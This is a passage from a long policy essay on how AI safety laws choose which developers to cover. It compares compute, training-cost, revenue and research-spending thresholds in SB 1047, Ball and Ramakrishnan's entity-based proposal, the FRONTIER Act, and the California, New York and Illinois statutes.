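Later work has weakened the bond argument. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks, mainly after releases that were good news about AI progress according to a crowdsourced forecast. The simple theory predicts the opposite. In the 2025 version of the paper, Andrews and Farboodi said that in a simple model the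 fall would mean that investors had become less optimistic about growth, less worried about extreme outcomes, or both. In the 2026 version, they suggest instead that investors may be taking transformative AI seriously.

Economic models can also predict either a rise or a fall in interest rates. In Maresca's (2025) model, expecting transformative AI raises interest rates well before any breakthrough. In his later model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), annual growth rises from 2% to 11%, the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. This could happen if, for example, people who expected to lose their wages to automation bought safe bonds as insurance. Maresca advises caution about using bond yields to measure expectations of AI, which seems right as long as economists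 disagree about which way yields should move. Chow and his co-authors' argument is still useful against the claim that investors are sure of a boom and that everyone benefits from it about equally.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

The most useful missing figure is how companies divide scarce chips between research and customers. A company that keeps 100,000 chips for research when customers would pay $2 an hour for each gives up about $1.75 billion a year. That lost revenue is a direct measure of how much the company expects research to be worth. Neither ordinary demand nor a slump in sales can explain the choice, though fear of rivals still could.

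Forecasters could look for signs that a company is investing out of fear of falling behind by watching how it responds when a competitor slows down. A company driven mainly by its own expectations would keep most of its plans, while one driven by rivalry should cut its orders. An enforceable agreement to slow development would be the clearest test. A delay by a single company is more ambiguous because its rivals might see a chance to get ahead.

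If ordinary demand explains the investment, investment should follow sales, with a lag for construction. The results of October 2026 were a poor test of this. Alphabet kept its investment plan even though its advertising business slowed, but its cloud revenue had doubled, so demand still gave it a reason to continue. If cloud growth fell sharply for several quarters and companies still raised their research budgets, the demand explanation would be much less convincing.

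Overinvestment should eventually show up as idle chips, falling rental prices and cancelled contracts. Moerdler thinks that if the shortage of computing power eases, the danger is greatest for specialised compute suppliers, which depend on expensive borrowing and continued demand for rentals. A lower investment plan isn't enough to show overinvestment, because it can also result from limited supply. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion in October because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

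## California's SB 1047 and its $100 million test for a single model

Capital expenditure shows what a company expects overall, but a law that imposes duties on particular models needs a figure for each model. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to AI models that took more than $100 million of compute to train. Both houses of the legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

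### What the bill counted

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) imposed duties on developers of "covered models". A model was covered only if its training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and those operations cost more than $100 million.

The bill required developers to calculate the cost of training from the average market price of cloud computing when training began. A company that owned its chips therefore had to price the run as if it had rented them, which for GPT-4 would have meant about $80 million instead of $40 million. Salaries and data did not count. The bill gave no rule for experiments and discarded runs, so it left open much of the dispute over whose costs count.

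The bill fixed the price of computing at the start of training, so developers could know beforehand whether it applied. But developers made the estimate themselves, and it only had to be reasonable. Cloud prices vary with the supplier and the length of the contract. A run of 80 million chip-hours would cost $160 million at $2 an hour, but at $1.20 an hour it would cost $96 million, just under the $100 million threshold.

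The timing mattered because the first duties came before training. The developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol. Before using or releasing the model, it had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and from 2026 it had to hire an outside auditor every year. These duties were much heavier than registration, so each false positive would have burdened a developer more.

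The cost estimate also capped the fines. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek up to 10% of the training run's cost at cloud prices for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a $150 million run, those caps would be $15 million and $45 million.

A separate rule applied to fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on additional data. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3×10^25 operations, and spent more than $10 million doing so, created a new covered model and took on a developer's duties. At the earlier estimate of $69 million to $160 million for 10^26 operations, 3×10^25 operations cost $21 million to $48 million. The $10 million condition therefore made no difference in 2024, and would have mattered only once 10^26 operations cost less than about $33 million.

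One provision of the bill addressed intent directly. It required companies that rented out very large computing clusters to identify any customer using enough compute to train a covered model, and to assess whether the customer intended to train one.

### Why the sponsors added a dollar figure

The bill originally used compute alone to determine which models it covered. Transformer's *Wiener* reports that the senator announced the added $100 million condition by saying "We're not looking to cover startups" and that he wanted the bill to be "light touch". According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, he described the bill's targets as the "well-resourced developers of the largest and most powerful frontier models".

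The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed in *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, its analysis for a June 2024 hearing, that only the legislature could change the $100 million figure. A state agency would reset the compute thresholds every year from 2027, but the dollar thresholds would move only with inflation. The $10 million condition for fine-tuning came later, and *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* presents it as permanent protection for people who build on openly released models.

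The bill's sponsors saw a $100 million training run mainly as evidence that a developer could afford to comply. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* similarly argues that a large training run is a sign of resources, but that smaller developers will cross a fixed FLOP threshold as prices fall, and a cost condition can exempt them.

A company's spending is better evidence of what it can afford than of what it expects its model to do. A company that can pay $100 million for compute can very probably pay an auditor, whatever it thinks its model will be able to do. The sponsors needed the compute condition to support their claim about capability. The Assembly committee's analysis described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", which was a claim about the technology rather than the developers' finances. Requiring both conditions limited the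 bill to models that were probably powerful and came from companies that were certainly rich.

### An earlier argument over $10 million

People on the internet forum LessWrong had argued about a much lower cost threshold the year before. The Center for AI Policy (2023), a new advocacy group in Washington, wanted a federal agency to license frontier AI. Its draft definition covered any model that met at least one of several criteria, including a training cost of $10 million, a training set of a trillion tokens, and a score of 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

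Commenters quickly pointed out that the definition would cover a large part of the open-source community. Dozens of fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 2 already scored above 70%, and many other open models had trained on more than a trillion tokens. One commenter, Bleys, thought test scores would go out of date very quickly and suggested relying on the $10 million cost trigger, perhaps exclusively.

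Another commenter replied that cost had a similar flaw, because cheaper chips and better algorithms reduce the cost of a given model every year, and preferred "effective compute", which counts operations but gives more weight to those that run better algorithms. A third calculated that if algorithms become twice as efficient every year, 10^24 operations will achieve in ten years what takes 10^27 today. This commenter concluded that the threshold, whether in FLOP or dollars, should fall over time, perhaps by half each year. Bleys had also suggested lowering the dollar figure annually if this was a concern.

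Both remedies have problems. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute. A $10 million threshold that halves every year would fall to about $310,000 after five years, which many university laboratories could spend. The threshold might follow capability fairly well, but it would no longer single out developers making an unusually large commitment.

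The Center for AI Policy dropped the token trigger in response to the criticism. It defended a broad definition by arguing that the definition only set the limits of the agency's authority, and that developers of clearly harmless models would get a fast-track exemption. By contrast, SB 1047's cost threshold was ten times higher, and it rose with inflation instead of falling. At 3% inflation, $100 million becomes about $116 million after five years.

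### How a dollar line and a FLOP line drift apart

If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million today and the price of compute falls 30% a year, then after t years:

cost of 10^26 operations = $100 million × 0.7^t

operations that $100 million buys = 10^26 ÷ 0.7^t

| Years from now | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 1.0×10^26 |
| 1 | $70 million | 1.4×10^26 |
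| 2 | $49 million | 2.0×10^26 |
| 3 | $34 million | 2.9×10^26 |
| 4 | $24 million | 4.2×10^26 |
| 5 | $17 million | 5.9×10^26 |

After five years, a law with a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations would cover projects that cost $17 million. If the threshold were instead fixed at $100 million, the law would still apply only to large budgets, but it would exempt models trained with almost six times as much compute as the largest models exempt today.

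A 30% annual fall in prices is close to the 2.1-year doubling mentioned earlier. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) has a slower central projection. Each year, a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing power as the year before, so prices fall 23% a year and the $100 million run would still cost about $27 million after five years.

Better algorithms allow more capable models to fall under both thresholds. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, as mentioned earlier, then five years from now a run of 10^26 operations will achieve what would take about 10^28 today, and a $100 million run will achieve what would take about 6×10^28. Neither threshold therefore holds capability constant, though the dollar threshold will allow six times more effective compute than the FLOP threshold. The size of the algorithmic effect is very uncertain. Epoch AI cites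 estimates from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, which compound to between 19-fold and about 4,200-fold over five years. CNAS's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) put the combined effect of hardware and algorithms at roughly 1,000-fold in five years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million today could be matched for $100,000 five years from now.

The $100 million threshold is a better measure of effort, because someone still has to approve the money and it could still have been spent on something else. But its meaning changes as the industry grows. If the largest training run costs $100 million today and that cost grows 2.4-fold a year, the largest run will cost about $8 billion in five years. A company that spends $100 million on a model then will be making a serious investment, but it probably won't be trying to build the best model in the world.

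Because SB 1047 required both conditions, the one that was harder to meet determined which models it covered. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, complained that the amendment said "and" instead of "or". He expected the price of 10^26 operations to fall below $100 million within the year, after which the compute condition would have no effect and the law would weaken with every further fall in prices. By the estimates used earlier, the price was already $69 million for developers who trained with 8-bit numbers. For those using 16-bit numbers, it was $160 million and would have taken about 16 months to reach $100 million if prices fell 30% a year.

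The state agency could not have fixed this by changing the compute threshold. Once the dollar condition was the stricter one, lowering the compute threshold would have covered no additional models, and raising it could only have exempted some. If the bill had joined the two conditions with "or", however, it would eventually have covered the $17 million projects, which Wiener was trying to avoid.

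### How many models would cross the line

Epoch AI projected how many models would pass a fixed compute threshold in future years, which indicates the workload a regulator would face. Its researchers estimated the largest training run of each year from investment, chip prices and the length of runs. They assumed that other models would be spread out below the largest one much as they have been since 2010.

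The first notable model in their data above 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. The central projection is about 10 such models by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure would be 61 if investment stalled and 528 if it boomed. These counts include only notable models and treat a model and its later refinements as one, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count once. A regulator who had to deal with every released version would have more models to cover.

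SB 1047's fixed dollar condition would have reduced the number of models covered, but perhaps by no more than about half, because training budgets are growing so fast. On the 30% path, starting from $100 million in mid-2024, $100 million buys about 7×10^26 operations by the start of 2030. Every model above 10^27 operations would then still meet the cost condition, and Epoch AI projects more than 100 of those by 2030. The bill would therefore have applied to between 100 and 235 notable models, if all their developers were subject to California law.

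### Three invented projects

The table applies the bill to three imaginary projects in 2024, using the higher and lower of the earlier price estimates.

| Project | Operations at $160 million per 10^26 | Operations at $69 million per 10^26 | Covered model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model, $150 million | 9.4×10^25 | 2.2×10^26 | Only at the lower price |
| General model of equal ability, $20 million | 1.3×10^25 | 2.9×10^25 | No |
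| Model for one narrow scientific task, $150 million | 9.4×10^25 | 2.2×10^26 | Only at the lower price |

The $150 million general model is the kind the sponsors had in mind, but the bill might not have covered it. A developer training with 16-bit numbers would have got slightly less than the required 10^26 operations for that money. The bill counted 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, so a developer with the same budget could have crossed the threshold by using 8-bit numbers. After a year of falling prices, at $112 million per 10^26 operations, $150 million would have bought 1.3×10^26, enough for the 16-bit developer to cross it too.

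The developer of the $20 million model would have had no duties under the bill, even though the model is assumed to do everything the first one can. Leaving out a $20 million project is at least defensible if the threshold is meant to identify developers who can afford auditors, but it is a false negative if the threshold is meant to identify dangerous capabilities. Training the cheaper model to imitate the expensive model's answers would make little difference, because the fine-tuning rule applied only to developers who started from a covered model's own parameters.

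Under SB 1047, a company that also had a covered model could not stop its employees from warning the state about a dangerous model below the threshold. This rule did not apply to a company whose only model cost $20 million.

Nothing in the definition required a covered model to be general-purpose, so at the lower price the bill would have applied to a weather model as much as to a chatbot. The weather model's developer may expect it to be very valuable to a few hundred meteorologists and useless to everyone else. The committee's amendments in June removed the bill's limited-duty exemption, so the developer would still have needed a safety protocol and a yearly audit. But the bill tied many of the precautions to what was reasonable or appropriate to the risk, which should be fairly little for a weather model. The same duties would seem far too light for an equally narrow model that designed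 viruses.

### Newsom's veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a key question was whether to base the threshold on cost and computation or on a system's actual risks. He argued that a bill covering only "the most expensive and large-scale models" could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether anyone used it in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

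Newsom was right that a cost threshold misses some dangerous models, and Hooker had already made a similar argument about compute thresholds. DeepSeek's V3, released three months after the veto, partly supported Newsom's point. It showed that a cheap model can be as capable as an expensive one, though not that it is as dangerous.

The complaint is weaker as a reason for the veto. A bill that covers some dangerous models reduces risk more than no bill, unless it makes people careless, and Newsom gave no evidence that it would. Covering small models would also have put duties on many more developers, despite his concern about holding back innovation. His veto message proposed no test for deciding which small models to cover.

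The second complaint concerns regulating models by business sector or application, which Colorado's AI legislation did and SB 1047 did not, as the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) pointed out. Regulating by application makes sense for harms such as discrimination in hiring, which depend on who uses a model and for what. It makes less sense for the harms SB 1047 was about, because someone planning a cyberattack can use a model that its developer sells for writing emails. But the complaint does apply to the imaginary weather model.

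In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi objected that restrictions on how people use AI systems cannot be enforced if developers are allowed to build those systems unsafely. This is persuasive for models that anyone can download, but less so for models that run on the developer's own computers, because the developer can watch for misuse and cut off customers.

Despite his veto, Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he wrote that a California-only law might well be warranted. West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reports that he also announced that several academics, including the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, would analyze the risks and capabilities of leading models.

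### Startups, and the supporters' replies

Much of the opposition concerned smaller companies and innovation. According to WebJosh's *California governor vetoes AI safety bill*, critics, including Democratic members of Congress, argued that the threat of punishment would stifle innovation in a young field. Trade associations such as the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet also opposed the bill.

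Supporters replied that most startups would have no duties under the bill. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, published on the supporters' website, said that the bill applied to an extremely small set of developers. Zvi wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that a company's duties depended on whether it trained a $100 million model, spent $10 million fine-tuning one, or rented out a very large computing cluster. The bill's text supports them, since a startup that spent $5 million on training could not have become the developer of a covered model.

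A few startups raise enough money to train a model that costs more than $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought the bill would not impose exorbitant costs even on them, because the risk assessments it required largely matched what developers already claimed to do. The committee's analysis gave no cost figure, but compliance would probably cost little compared with training. If audits and paperwork came to $3 million a year, they would add 2% to the cost of a $150 million run.

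The supporters' reply is less complete for startups that depend on other companies' open models. Under the bill, the original developer had to take reasonable care that modified versions of its model did not cause critical harm. A cautious company might therefore not release its model, and the startup would lose access even though the bill placed no duty on the startup itself. Wiener had promised to clarify that developers would not be liable after someone else significantly fine-tuned their model. In the final text, responsibility clearly passed to the second company only if its fine-tuning met both the 3×10^25 and the $10 million conditions, and very few startups would have spent that much.

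The text was also unclear about cheaper modifications. Read literally, its definition of a "derivative" included a lightly fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. A copy fine-tuned for $1 million would therefore be neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one. This might have reassured companies that release open models, but it also let someone cheaply turn a covered model into one that nobody had a clear duty to control.

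The cost of one model is also an imperfect guide to how rich its developer is. A company could have spent $450 million training five models at $90 million each without developing a covered model, while a startup that spent all its money on one $110 million run might have developed one. GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill* quoted Wiener calling the veto a "setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations", though his bill had no test for the size of a corporation. California's later law, SB 53, kept the 10^26 line but reserved its strictest rules for companies with high revenue, as the Center for Data Innovation notes.

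## The proposal to count a company's yearly spending on AI research

An entity-based trigger, which depends on a company's characteristics instead of a single model's, would close the gap that SB 1047 left for a company with five $90 million models. Dean Ball, who later joined the White House science office, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan make the fullest case for such a trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They want laws on frontier AI to cover any company whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds a set amount.

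### What the sample text requires

Ball and Ramakrishnan drafted two definitions to illustrate the idea. The first defines the relevant research as activity intended to develop or train advanced models on extensive, diverse data, with the "express or foreseeable aim" of enabling a model to do a wide range of intellectual tasks, solve problems in several domains, and adapt or reason at least about as well as a typical person. The second covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on such research in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

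The proposal covers a developer only if it spends enough on building AI meant to do a wide range of intellectual tasks. No amount of spending on the hypothetical weather model, which SB 1047 might have covered, would count, because weather models aren't built for that purpose.

An express aim is one the company states, for instance in its charter or to its investors. The word "foreseeable" covers companies that don't state their aims. The sample text doesn't define it, but courts often ask what a reasonable person in the same position would have expected. A company that spent $1 billion training general language models would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen them doing many different things. It could more easily dispute the part about "typical human cognition", which has no agreed measure.

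This test comes closer to intent than one based on the cost of a single model, but a company could still meet it without intending anything, because of what it should have foreseen. It also covers only the aim of building a capable system, not of selling it widely or doing harm with it.

Counting planned spending makes the law apply sooner. Suppose a new company raises $5 billion in January and budgets $2 billion for research that year. Under the sample text, it is covered once it adopts the budget. If the law counted only the previous year's spending, the company would not be covered until the following January, by which time it might already have trained its first model. A regulator could find evidence of the plan in board papers, chip contracts and presentations to investors, whom the company has good reason not to mislead.

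However, a company could easily understate its plans, for example by budgeting $990 million and then overspending. It could also underestimate its spending by mistake. According to Amodei, developers move chips from customers to research when sales disappoint, so a company that planned $900 million of research might end up doing $1.2 billion. The test of past spending would cover both companies, but a year late. The planning test also applies only to the current calendar year, so a company that commits $3 billion in November to next year's research isn't covered until January.

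### Why count companies instead of models

Much of the technical argument is based on OpenAI's o1, which performs better with more inference compute, and a training threshold does not count that compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that o1-mini, a far smaller version, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly not have been covered by SB 1047. A few months later o3-mini, another small model, matched the full o1 in both subjects.

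Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, makes a similar argument about laws in several countries. He warns that the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations may miss the real source of a reasoning model's abilities unless regulators interpret "cumulative compute used for training" quite broadly. He was writing when several companies were reportedly disappointed with their largest pre-training runs. OpenAI has since partly credited pre-training for GPT-6 Astra, so the suggestion that the era of pre-training was ending now looks premature, but the point about inference doesn't depend on that suggestion.

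Training compute is also getting harder to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what a regulator should do about a model that keeps learning after release. Counting all the compute used to run it would make the total enormous and nearly meaningless. They also imagine a developer using a covered model to discover a much more efficient design, then training a powerful new model that falls below the threshold. Someone would have to decide whether the new model should be covered too, and whether it matters if human researchers did half the work.

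Counting a company's yearly research spending avoids the second puzzle, because the same budget pays for both models. It doesn't entirely avoid the first, because if a model learns while it serves customers, accountants would have to decide how much of the cost of serving them is research.

One could instead regulate models found to have dangerous capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for those capabilities. This is a serious drawback because the public currently depends on developers to do much of the looking.

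Their other main argument is that a rule about individual models could miss risks that come from a company's conduct rather than from any single model. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems. Two of its models might also be dangerous only in combination, such as a skilled autonomous agent that lacks hazardous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it.

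Rules for companies can also work without a definition of a "new model". Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered developer might regularly report any major capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in its systems, released or not. This could be useful for models like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved before launch. A regular report would have included it, even though a duty to publish test results on release would never have applied.

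These arguments support putting duties on companies more than they support using spending to choose which companies. A law could also cover all of a developer's conduct once the developer had trained one model with 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this hybrid could be a sensible intermediate step, though they think it would keep some of the drawbacks of measuring models.

The case for using spending in particular depends more on stability. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the companies at the frontier, and their spending, to change far more slowly than the models do. They are probably right about the companies, but spending has been rising quickly. OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose about 1.8-fold between 2024 and 2025, and at that rate a company spending $100 million a year would pass $1 billion in about four years. Legislators would have to revise the spending threshold from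 time to time, but they could do that without redefining what counts as training.

### Banks and drugs

American law already uses both approaches. Regulators supervise banks largely as institutions, with requirements that vary with characteristics such as size. For medicines, the requirements apply first to the individual drug. Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute the difference partly to how fast the products change. Financial products change constantly, whereas developing a drug takes years and the process changes little from year to year.

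They also think the risks of AI after a sale are more like those of banking than of drug manufacturing, because developers have to keep watching for users whose prompts get around a model's safeguards and for web pages with hidden instructions that hijack it. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a pill that has left the factory usually doesn't become more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does later.

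The comparison fits models that run on the developer's own computers. A model that anyone can download is more like the pill, since the developer can no longer monitor or withdraw it. For those models, much of the useful scrutiny has to come before release, as it does with drugs.

The comparison with large banks also gives little support for using research spending as the measure. A large bank is dangerous partly because so many people and firms would lose money if it failed. The nearest equivalent for an AI company is the number of people and businesses that depend on its systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan's own example is a system with hundreds of millions of users, but a company can spend $1 billion on research and have no users.

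### Three developers that test the rule

Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, is the obvious example of a laboratory without a product. Ball cited it in *Be It Enacted*, an October 2025 post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that proposed a federal law. He noted that the company was spending large sums on research and didn't intend to release anything to the public until it reached superintelligence. He thought the public had a clear interest in knowing how it handled the risks.

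The company states its aim very explicitly, but it might not meet the sample text's threshold of $1 billion in yearly spending. Press reports in April 2025 put its total funding at about $3 billion, and as a private company it doesn't publish its spending. If it spread $3 billion over five years, it would spend $600 million a year and stay well below the threshold. If it spent the money in two years, it would be covered. A law meant to cover such laboratories would need a lower threshold or a way to count money raised as well as money spent.

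Ball's 2025 proposal has separate tests for research spending and wide use. Developers that spend enough on research would have to disclose how they test for and reduce severe risks, and those with enough monthly users would have to publish a specification of how their models should behave. Ball expected Character.AI, which makes popular companion chatbots, to meet the user test but probably not the spending test, and Safe Superintelligence to do the reverse. With two tests, lawmakers don't have to assume that an expensive system will have many users.

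Whether a large firm is covered can depend on how it allocates shared costs. A firm might spend $5 billion a year on AI: $3.8 billion on narrow systems, such as those that choose advertisements, $700 million on general-purpose models, and $500 million on chips and software that both groups share. Only the general-purpose work has the required aim. The firm is covered if it assigns all of the shared cost to that work, for a total of $1.2 billion, but not if it assigns half, for a total of $950 million.

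How hardware is counted can matter even more. Suppose that in one year a developer spends $2 billion on chips that will last five years and $300 million on researchers. Its cash spending that year is $2.3 billion, but if it spreads the cost of the chips evenly over their life, the figure is $700 million. The sample text doesn't specify which figure counts.

A capable developer can fall below the $1 billion line on either method. Over twelve months, MiniMax reported $141 million of R&D compute spending and Z.ai reported $216 million, and adding salaries would probably leave both far short. DeepSeek may have spent only tens of millions of dollars on the experiments and final runs behind V3 and R1, but SemiAnalysis estimated that its servers cost about $1.6 billion. If DeepSeek bought most of them for AI research in a single year, it could have crossed the line that year and dropped below it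 the next.

### Split budgets and cheaper dangerous models

A company might try to avoid being covered by dividing its research among several subsidiaries, each spending less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law has dealt with this tactic before. Courts sometimes "pierce the veil" of a company and hold its owners responsible, or pool the assets and debts of related companies in a bankruptcy. Labour law can treat closely integrated businesses as one employer, and banking law has tests for whether one company controls another. Only a few companies could claim to be at the frontier, so the sudden appearance of many small research subsidiaries would be easy to notice.

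That works well against sham subsidiaries but deals less completely with real partnerships. If a laboratory spends $700 million and an independent cloud company contributes $500 million of computing in return for shares, the project costs $1.2 billion, but neither company necessarily controls the other. The law would have to specify whether donated or discounted computing counts as the laboratory's spending, and at what price.

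Ball and Ramakrishnan take the problem of cheaper dangerous models more seriously, granting that dangerous capabilities might spread until models well behind the frontier could help many people build biological weapons. Regulating the largest companies would not be enough then, but they think it would still be necessary, because the newest systems would bring their own risks and someone would have to study them.

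They admit they have no very good answer for the rest. They think a second law with a different entity-based trigger might cover smaller firms if only a manageable number of them had the dangerous models, but they doubt this would last. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They are more confident about making critical infrastructure harder to attack, which would help regardless of how much the attacker's model cost.

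A spending threshold has limits. Early tests of o1 could have warned a government to expect models like R1, but they could not have shown which developers would build them.

### The thresholds in later proposals

Anthropic published a proposal on 7 July 2025, the same day as Ball and Ramakrishnan. *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* gave, as examples, thresholds of around $100 million in yearly revenue or around $1 billion in yearly research or capital spending. Anthropic said it had discussed these figures internally, and it invited start-ups to give their views. The accompanying *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* combines computing power, computing cost, test results, revenue and research spending, but gives no numbers. Including capital spending would cover a developer still building its data centres.

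By June 2026, Anthropic had settled on firmer numbers. It proposed covering developers of models that take more than 10^25 operations to train, if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research and development budget exceeds $1 billion (Anthropic 2026). It wanted a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year, and suggested adding a threshold based on capabilities if dangerous models became cheaper to train. That autumn it gave members of Congress a draft bill based on this framework, according to the law firm Baker Botts (*Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). The draft sets a separate $1 billion threshold for the damage a model must threaten before a court can block it.

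*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes covering any developer that has trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. The $100 million figure comes from SB 1047, but ARI applies it to a developer's total training spending rather than to each model. The company with five $90 million models would therefore easily meet the spending threshold, and would be covered if one of those models reached 10^26 operations.

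The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, gives the most detailed definition of spending. It has two tiers, both for developers that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations. "Large" developers would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. For "very large" developers, a licensed organisation would also assess whether the safety measures are adequate.

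| Proposal | Training compute | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) | No condition | More than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research last year, or planned for this year |
| Anthropic (2025) | No figure | Examples only: about $100 million of revenue, or about $1 billion of research or capital spending, a year |
| Anthropic (2026) | More than 10^25 | More than $500 million of AI revenue or $1 billion of AI research spending a year |
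| ARI (2026) | At least 10^26, trained or begun | At least $100 million on training in the past year |
| FRONTIER Act, large | More than 10^26, trained or begun | More than $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, very large | More than 10^26, trained or begun | More than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over 36 months |

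OpenAI and Google refer to capabilities instead of spending in their proposals. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contains no figure for compute, revenue or spending. OpenAI would build a federal law on existing state laws and have outside experts periodically assess developers above "specified capability thresholds", which it leaves for others to specify. Google proposed a regulatory body that industry would fund and a federal agency would supervise. Gondwe (2026) explains in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* that Google uses "frontier AI" for the most advanced models, which can create serious risks to national security or public safety. This definition describes the concern more directly than a budget does, but someone has to test a model before applying the definition.

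The FRONTIER Act settles two questions that the sample text leaves open. Spending counts when a company pays or incurs it, even if its accountants spread the cost over several years, so the developer with $2 billion of new chips would have to count nearly all of that amount at once if it bought them for AI development. The bill also adds together the spending of affiliated companies. But its definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, could exclude a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. A court might well read the definition more broadly, but the provision should close this loophole.

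None of the three 2026 proposals with dollar figures kept Ball and Ramakrishnan's tests of purpose and planned spending. ARI and the FRONTIER Act look ahead differently, by covering a developer once it has begun a large enough training run. Some invented developers, each spending at a steady rate for three years, illustrate the effects. The first three have each trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and spent at least $200 million a year on training. The large firm, the one with the shared chips, earns several billion dollars a year from AI. The last developer's best model took 3×10^24 operations to train, about as many as DeepSeek's V3.

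| Developer | Ball and Ramakrishnan | Anthropic (2026) | ARI | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no revenue, $1.2 billion a year | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Laboratory with no revenue, $600 million a year | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Large firm, $5 billion a year on AI, mostly narrow | Depends on shared costs | Covered | Covered | Covered as very large |
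| Follower, $60 million a year | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The FRONTIER Act's revenue condition is low, averaging about $17 million a year, so almost any developer with a successful product would meet it. But a laboratory with no revenue is exempt from the duties of both tiers, however much it spends. Replacing "and" with "or" would cover the first two laboratories, since both spend more than $1 billion over 36 months. The change would also cover a company with $50 million of revenue and modest research spending, if it had trained a large enough model.

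Without a test of purpose, the Act counts the large firm's advertising systems as AI development. That puts the firm in the strictest tier even though it spends at most $1.2 billion a year on general-purpose models. The compute condition still keeps a carmaker that spends billions on self-driving software out of that tier, but only until it trains a large general model.

The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* observes that Anthropic would be subject to the bill it drafted. The spending threshold, at least, doesn't seem designed to exempt the company, though it would exempt smaller competitors. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic put at least $5.93 billion of compute into research, training and its own use of its models, several times the yearly limit it proposed.

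Anthropic and ARI both want regulators to adjust the thresholds as technology changes. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would review the thresholds at least every two years, but it could only raise them. That would keep the number of covered companies manageable as budgets grow. But if a dangerous capability became much cheaper to develop, only Congress could lower the threshold.

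## Revenue in place of spending in California, New York and Illinois law

Three state laws on frontier AI developers, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, select developers by training compute and put the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million of revenue in the previous year. None of them uses a spending threshold. New York originally passed a test based on $100 million of compute spending but replaced it within a year.

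### Who the statutes cover

Each law defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" also meets the revenue condition. The table is based on the California statute as copied in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the amended New York act in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

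| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
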